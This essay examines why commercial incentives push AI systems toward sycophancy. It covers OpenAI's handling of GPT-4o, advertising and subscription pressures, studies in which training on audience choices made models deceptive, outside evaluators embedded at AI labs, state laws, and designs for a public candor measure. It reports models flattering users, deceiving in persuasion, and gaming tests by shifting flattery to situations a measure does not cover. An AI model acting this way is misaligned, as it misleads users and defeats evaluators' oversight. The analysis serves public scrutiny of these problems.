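In an August 2025 post called *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI wrote that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came to do. But it also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. That inference is more reasonable for someone who returns with another programming problem than for someone who returns because ChatGPT always agrees with them. OpenAI already knew from the April 2025 trial of GPT-4o that a sycophantic model could bring people back more often.

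A few days after the post, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Many users were upset because they found the new model cold, and some had come to think of GPT-4o as a friend. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days. It then made GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question", and said that its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

OpenAI's restoration of the older model shows that customers can limit a developer's control even when training succeeds. OpenAI had made a less sycophantic model and could have kept it as the only option, but customers objected and it gave some of them the old one back. When CMS removed the pain questions from HCAHPS, patients who had liked their doctors' readiness to prescribe opioids could not put pressure on CMS by canceling a subscription.

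Not all of these complaints were demands for flattery. People had built GPT-4o into their routines and creative projects, and OpenAI removed it with little notice. A model can also be warm without being sycophantic, although training for warmth has made some models more likely to endorse false beliefs.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure so far, and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

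In December, the Wall Street Journal described a memo in which Sam Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". The Journal linked this to the training on user feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI replied that it balances user feedback with expert review.

The phrase in the memo doesn't make clear what the company planned to do. User signals can make an assistant more useful. If someone asks for the same spreadsheet formula three times in slightly different words, the first two answers probably failed, and the assistant can be improved without making it more flattering. A thumbs-up after a conversation about a divorce is much riskier to train on. Expert review can distinguish between these cases, but it only helps if the experts' judgment can override growth figures, which it couldn't in April.

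The memos show that OpenAI's managers saw a conflict between a safer model and a popular one, and that they set a numerical goal for popularity but no comparable public goal for candor. Neither memo shows that OpenAI made its assistant more sycophantic to meet a target. The developers' own tests suggest that sycophancy has continued to fall since then, and Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear rise across the industry.

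OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, almost ten months after withdrawing the model's April 2025 update. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users that month, so this may still have been several hundred thousand people. Only paying subscribers could choose the model, so the 0.1% figure understates its popularity among them.

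### What different customers pay for

Hospitals have much less money at stake in approval than companies that sell assistants to the public. For a hospital with $100 million in base payments from Medicare, about $500,000 depends on the patient survey. A company that sells an assistant to the public depends on approval for nearly all of its income from those customers, because they can leave whenever they like.

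Small differences in how many users leave each week add up over a year. In a hypothetical example, 1% of an assistant's users leave each week, so about 59% remain after a year. If a more candid version raises the weekly loss to 1.2%, about 53% remain, which is a tenth fewer. An experiment with a few hundred people could not reliably detect a weekly difference of 0.2 percentage points, but a company with millions of users can easily detect it in an A/B test.

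How strong this pressure is, and what form it takes, depends on the source of the income.

A subscription brings in the same amount whether the customer uses the assistant for ten minutes a month or three hours a day. Each answer uses computing power that the company must pay for, so a subscriber who talks for hours is less profitable than one who gets a quick answer and renews. This weakens the company's incentive to prolong conversations, but it still has an incentive to make the assistant likable. The return of GPT-4o for paying customers is an example of that second incentive.

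*Advertising* rewards use more directly. A free user's extra hour of conversation is mostly a cost to the company unless it can earn money by showing advertisements. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements with American users on its free and cheapest plans. The company has promised to keep advertisements from influencing answers, not to show advertisers people's conversations, and not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT.

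The rule about answers addresses the obvious danger that an assistant might recommend a cold remedy because the remedy's maker paid. It does nothing about flattery, because an assistant can keep people talking by agreeing with them and never mention a product. Only the rule about time spent covers flattery. Zoë Hitzig's warning about eroding promises applies most to that rule, because following it means the company gives up income that grows with use.

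Business customers have more reason to want accuracy. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) summarizes an argument by the Financial Times' data editor that social media companies profit from attention, while AI companies' customers usually want facts, often for important business decisions. A firm that uses an assistant to check contracts loses money if the assistant approves a bad clause. The employee using the assistant is often not the one paying for it, so the employee's pleasure in being agreed with matters less.

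Developers often sell much the same model to businesses and the public, so pressure from businesses could make the consumer product more accurate too. But that pressure protects some kinds of candor better than others. A law firm will notice when a model misreads a contract, but has no reason to care how it responds to someone who is thinking of cutting off a friend. Developers can also give the consumer version a different personality through further training or a system prompt. And some businesses, such as a shop whose chatbot talks to customers, want an agreeable assistant.

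Makers of companion apps have the strongest reason to please users, because they sell the relationship itself. A companion that disagrees with its user may seem broken, even when an accounting tool that disagreed would just be doing its job. Meta's team for AI characters, for instance, judged its models mainly by how engaging they were.

Lawsuits can push companies in the other direction. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, barred people under 18 from open-ended conversations in November 2025 after it was sued over harm to minors. It gave up those users because keeping them had become too risky for the business.

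Courts have begun to impose similar costs on social media companies. Fortune (2026) reports that a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable in March for harm to children who used their services, and that a New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health. Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, also made some of the 11 AI models that Cheng and colleagues tested. None of the companies commented directly on that study.

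Lawsuits can make some kinds of flattery unprofitable, but they work best when the harm is severe and has an identifiable cause. If ChatGPT calls someone's plan to open a café brave and they lose their savings on it, they will have trouble proving that the compliment was to blame. Someone who never apologizes to a sister because of an assistant's flattery probably won't think of suing anyone.

### Whether competition must lead to flattery

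Two papers from Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania reach nearly opposite conclusions about competition. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, argue that competition can make AI models deceptive. They had two small open models write sales pitches for real products, statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. Another AI model, simulating readers with 20 different personalities, chose between two versions of each text, and they trained the model that wrote the texts on the winners.

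The trained models became somewhat more persuasive and usually less honest. Disinformation in one model's social media posts rose by 189%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%, but most changes were much smaller. False claims in the other model's sales pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, and disinformation in its social media posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and behavior, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Real people also chose one trained model's product descriptions in 56% of 925 comparisons, so the gain in persuasiveness wasn't limited to simulated readers.

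This is good evidence that training on an audience's choices can teach a model to deceive, but it isn't really evidence about competition between companies. The two competing texts could come from the same model, and a monopolist who trained on the same choices would get the same result. The simulation also leaves out what happens after a sale, when a buyer could notice that the description was false and buy from someone else next time. El and Zou measured deception and inflammatory language, not flattery of the reader.

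Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, show mathematically that competition can protect users even if no company fully shares their interests. Their main condition is that a weighted mix of the companies' interests comes close to the user's own:

$$u(a,y) \approx w_1U_1(a,y) + \dots + w_kU_k(a,y) + c$$

Here $u(a,y)$ is how good it is for the user to take action $a$ when the facts are $y$, and $U_i(a,y)$ is how good that is for company $i$. The weights $w_i$ can't be negative, and $c$ is a constant that doesn't affect which action is best.

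Their example is a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that drug A is worth 6 to a patient and drug B is worth 8, and that each company's model adds 3 for its own drug. Company A's model scores drug A at 9 and drug B at 8. Company B's model scores drug A at 6 and drug B at 11. The averages are 7.5 for drug A and 9.5 for drug B. Both are 1.5 higher than the drugs' worth to the patient, so drug B still ranks first. The companies' biases cancel out because they point in opposite directions.

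In one version of the model, the user tries every company's assistant and keeps the one that benefits them most. Collina and colleagues prove that in any stable outcome, the user does about as well as with a perfectly aligned assistant, as long as some mix of the companies' interests matches the user's closely enough. If the user were doing much worse, the match would mean that at least one company would also do better if the user had the aligned assistant. That company could offer one and win the user, so the outcome wouldn't be stable.

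Flattery could violate the condition, because every company that profits from approval is biased in the same direction. Suppose a candid answer is worth 8 to the user and a flattering one 6, and each company adds 3 to the flattering answer because flattery brings users back. Each company then values the candid answer at 8 and the flattering one at 9. Averaging their valuations gives the same result, so adding more companies with this bias doesn't help.

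A single company with different interests could help a lot, though. It might gain from offering the candid answer if it earns its money from businesses that need accuracy, or if it fears lawsuits more than it values engagement. In the model, offering that answer would be enough to win the user.

The model also depends on users being able to judge which assistant benefits them most, which may be the harder condition to meet. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the sycophantic responses as higher in quality, and Naveed and Fain's participants gave good ratings to a version that would abandon almost any correct answer under pressure. If people choose assistants by how good their answers seem, companies will compete on that basis. El and Zou's simulation is an example, since its readers had only the text to judge by.

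Competition should therefore encourage candor most where people soon find out whether advice was right. A programmer whose code doesn't run will soon try another assistant. A user who believes antibiotics help with colds gets no such correction, because the cold goes away in a week or so whatever the assistant says, and the user credits the antibiotics.

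## Who can check the developer's measure from outside

Users often can't tell whether advice was right, so someone else has to check whether an assistant is candid. The developer does most of this checking, and it also writes the rules, sets the weights in the reward and grades the results.

### A score that its owner can loosen

Outsiders may not notice when a developer weakens a safeguard in its reward. In the made-up example, an agreement penalty of 0.4 kept agreement with false beliefs at 30%. If the company halves the penalty because users are leaving, agreement rises to about 39%. Its published rules can still forbid flattery, and its published sycophancy score may not change if it also adopts a more lenient grader. A hospital that wanted HCAHPS loosened in the same way would have to persuade CMS in public, over several years.

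This can happen without bad faith. OpenAI weakened the restraint on GPT-4o's sycophancy unintentionally, and a company can also misread its own evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey in which it had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but judged that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support it. The miscount was a small error, but METR could find it only because Anthropic had shared the report and some unpublished material.

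Outsiders could detect the halved penalty without access to the reward. If they put the same 500 questions containing false beliefs to the assistant before and after the change, a rise from 30% to 39% would be very unlikely to be due to chance. But they would need to have started before the change and to have chosen questions of the kind it affected.

### The case for a private measure

A developer with a private test can change it as soon as it stops working. If an assistant stops openly praising bad plans and starts leaving out their risks instead, the developer can write a test for omissions the following week. A public measure with fixed questions would keep rewarding the assistant for not praising the plans. Publishing the questions also lets every company prepare for them, and the questions may enter the training data by accident, since developers collect text from the web.

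This is a good argument for keeping the questions secret, but not for letting the developer hold them. An exam board hides next year's questions from schools as well as students. A developer's private test is hidden from competitors and the public, but the company that trains the model can still see it.

A developer's freedom to change its tests helps candor only while the developer wants candor. When a company changes its tests as often as its models, outsiders can't tell whether a better score comes from a more candid assistant or an easier test. An outsider could hold a private test and replace its questions regularly, which would keep most of the benefit of being able to change the test.

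### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies began letting outside evaluators work inside them in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for six METR evaluators, who have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

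Redactions can still remove much of the evidence behind an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR shared its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The weights in a reward might be confidential for the same reason. If so, METR could report that an assistant's training favors flattery, but readers would have to trust that finding without seeing the weights.

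OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers the following work:

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether training encourages this |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |
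| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and how well monitoring works |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking |

The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, lists its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access they request. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot.

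Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. The terms of the arrangement, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, don't let OpenAI request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

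NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think these terms fall far short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees later described a Slack discussion of GPT-4o's sycophancy, but an assessor with the same access in April 2025 would have learned of it only if someone had mentioned it. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

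None of the assessors has announced plans to examine sycophancy, the weight of user approval in the reward, or the growth figures that OpenAI considers before a launch. Apollo, however, will have access to training data and records of changes made during training, to find out whether training rewards subversion. An assessor could use much the same material to find out whether training rewards flattery. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines, so it could look for flattery there.

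Outside evaluators have mostly concentrated on faults more dangerous than approval-seeking. According to OpenAI, outside tests of GPT-5 covered long autonomous tasks, scheming, deception, biological lab work and cyberattacks. This is reasonable with so few evaluators, but it leaves developers as almost the only people who know how much a user's thumbs-up counts in training.

These arrangements also depend on the companies' consent. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute in September 2026. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, although it considers pooled or government funding better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Payment alone may not be the main problem, since hospitals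 also pay the companies that survey their patients. But CMS approves those companies and sets the rules they follow, and no one yet does this for AI evaluators.

### What regulators and legislators have asked for

On December 9, 2025, 42 attorneys general sent a letter about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character.AI's owner. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), "sycophantic outputs" are those in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval, including by tailoring its responses to exploit human evaluators. This definition covers what training rewards as well as the tone of an answer. The attorneys general called such outputs "dark patterns", meaning designs that manipulate users, and warned that companies might already be liable for them under state law.

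In their letter, the attorneys general asked for policies on sycophantic outputs, procedures for recalling harmful models, safety tests and warnings, Inside Investigator reports. They also wanted companies to put safety before profit and allow outside audits, with auditors free to publish without the company's approval. The assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI don't quite have that freedom, because both companies can ask for redactions. The letter creates no new legal duties, so an attorney general who wanted to enforce its demands would have to convince a court that flattery breaks an existing law.

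The US Federal Trade Commission has stronger powers to obtain information. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and the owner of Character.AI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions, with a focus on children and teenagers. The questions include how the companies make money from engagement and how they test for harm before and after release. The commission issued the orders as part of a study, without accusing the companies of breaking the law. It can publish general findings from the study, but it normally keeps individual companies' answers confidential.

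New laws on companion chatbots mostly concern disclosure and suicide prevention. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users during long conversations that they aren't talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules, adds break reminders for minors, and lets people harmed by violations sue.

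An early version of California's SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging more use, and to submit to regular outside audits. The legislature removed both provisions before passing the bill. Another California bill, AB 1064, would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably put validating a child's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy, which is close to the definition of sycophancy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, arguing that such broad restrictions could amount to a complete ban for minors.

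Washington State went further in 2026 with HB 2225, which takes effect in January 2027. It requires companies to take reasonable measures to keep companion chatbots from using manipulative engagement techniques on minors. These techniques include excessive praise meant to create emotional attachment or prolong use.

The Washington law addresses flattery directly but does not cover adults. Under its wording, the purpose of the praise also matters. A transcript can show that a chatbot called a teenager brilliant six times, but probably not why. The best evidence of that purpose would be the company's reward weights and A/B test results, which a court might order it to produce. A developer could then have to explain its reward to a judge, even though none of these laws regulates rewards as such.

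### Designing a public measure

These laws and demands don't set a standard for how candid an assistant should be or a common way to measure candor. A public body or an independent nonprofit could create a measure like HCAHPS, with the same questions for every company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, similarly thinks evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

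#### Independent sampling

HCAHPS surveys a random sample of patients. The equivalent for an assistant would be a random sample of real conversations, but only the developer has those, and they are often very private.

In spring 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot program that let three outside research groups each study about 250,000 conversations with Claude. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages. Anthropic couldn't block a finding for being inconvenient, but its own research team had the final say on which data to share.

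One group, from Oxford, found that Claude's refusals and disagreements were associated with users pushing back, and its warmth with users being more positive. These early results don't show which caused which, but they come from ordinary use and concern the situation in which an assistant might give in.

The pilot also showed that results were sensitive to the wording of the questions, and that a poorly worded question could put conversations into misleading categories. These errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The researchers first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but people in that collection used AI more casually, so some questions that had worked there failed on Claude's conversations. A public measure would need a small set of real conversations that users had agreed to let people read, so that readers could catch the graders'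 mistakes.

Testers could also use ordinary accounts, much as mystery shoppers visit stores. They should test the product with its usual system prompt and memory, since a profile of the user can make an assistant more agreeable. They would learn how the assistant responds to their messages, but not how often real users send similar ones.

#### Fixed questions

The questions would have to cover more than false claims, and each would need written grading rules. Testers could write every factual question in two versions, one with the user right and one with the user wrong, to avoid rewarding an assistant that disagrees with everyone. They could also describe a quarrel between two sisters once from each sister's side. If the assistant tells each sister that she was entirely right and the other entirely wrong, it has contradicted itself, so the testers don't have to decide who was right. Undeserved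 praise is harder to test, but testers could submit the same weak business plan as the user's own and as a stranger's, and compare the feedback.

#### Private test items

Testers can't keep their questions completely private, because every message they send goes to the developer's servers. The company might recognize the test and train on it, or might train on it unknowingly as part of a large collection of user data. Testers would need to use ordinary accounts, opt out of training where the product allows it, and replace questions regularly.

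If testers reuse a third of the questions from one round in the next, they can compare results over time and check whether developers have prepared for the test. Suppose an assistant gives sycophantic answers to 10% of the old questions and 18% of equally difficult new ones. With 500 questions of each kind, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, and the new questions would give the better estimate of how the assistant behaves.

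#### When companies train toward it

New questions can reveal that a model has learned the old ones, but not that it has switched to a kind of flattery the test doesn't cover. Suppose the measure covers half of the situations in which an assistant might flatter someone, and the assistant starts out flattering users in 20% of situations, covered or not. Training toward the measure then lowers the rate to 5% in the covered situations, while the rate in the others rises to 25%. The published score improves by three quarters, but the overall rate falls only from 20% to 15%.

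This would still be an improvement, so a measure that companies train toward has some value. But the measure would become a worse guide to which assistant is most candid. A company that had reduced flattery of every kind from 20% to 10% would have a published score of 10%, twice its competitor's 5%, even though its assistant flattered people less often overall.

The loss would probably be greater if more depended on the score. A score in a nonprofit's report might influence some customers, but a score that decided government contracts or fines would give every developer a reason to train for it. HCAHPS has the same problem, but hospitals have no copy of their patients to practice on, while a developer can quickly build a grader much like the public one and train against it.

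A partial remedy is a second set of tests that changes each year, covers different kinds of flattery and doesn't count toward the main score. If the main score improves while results on the second set get worse, the main measure needs revising.
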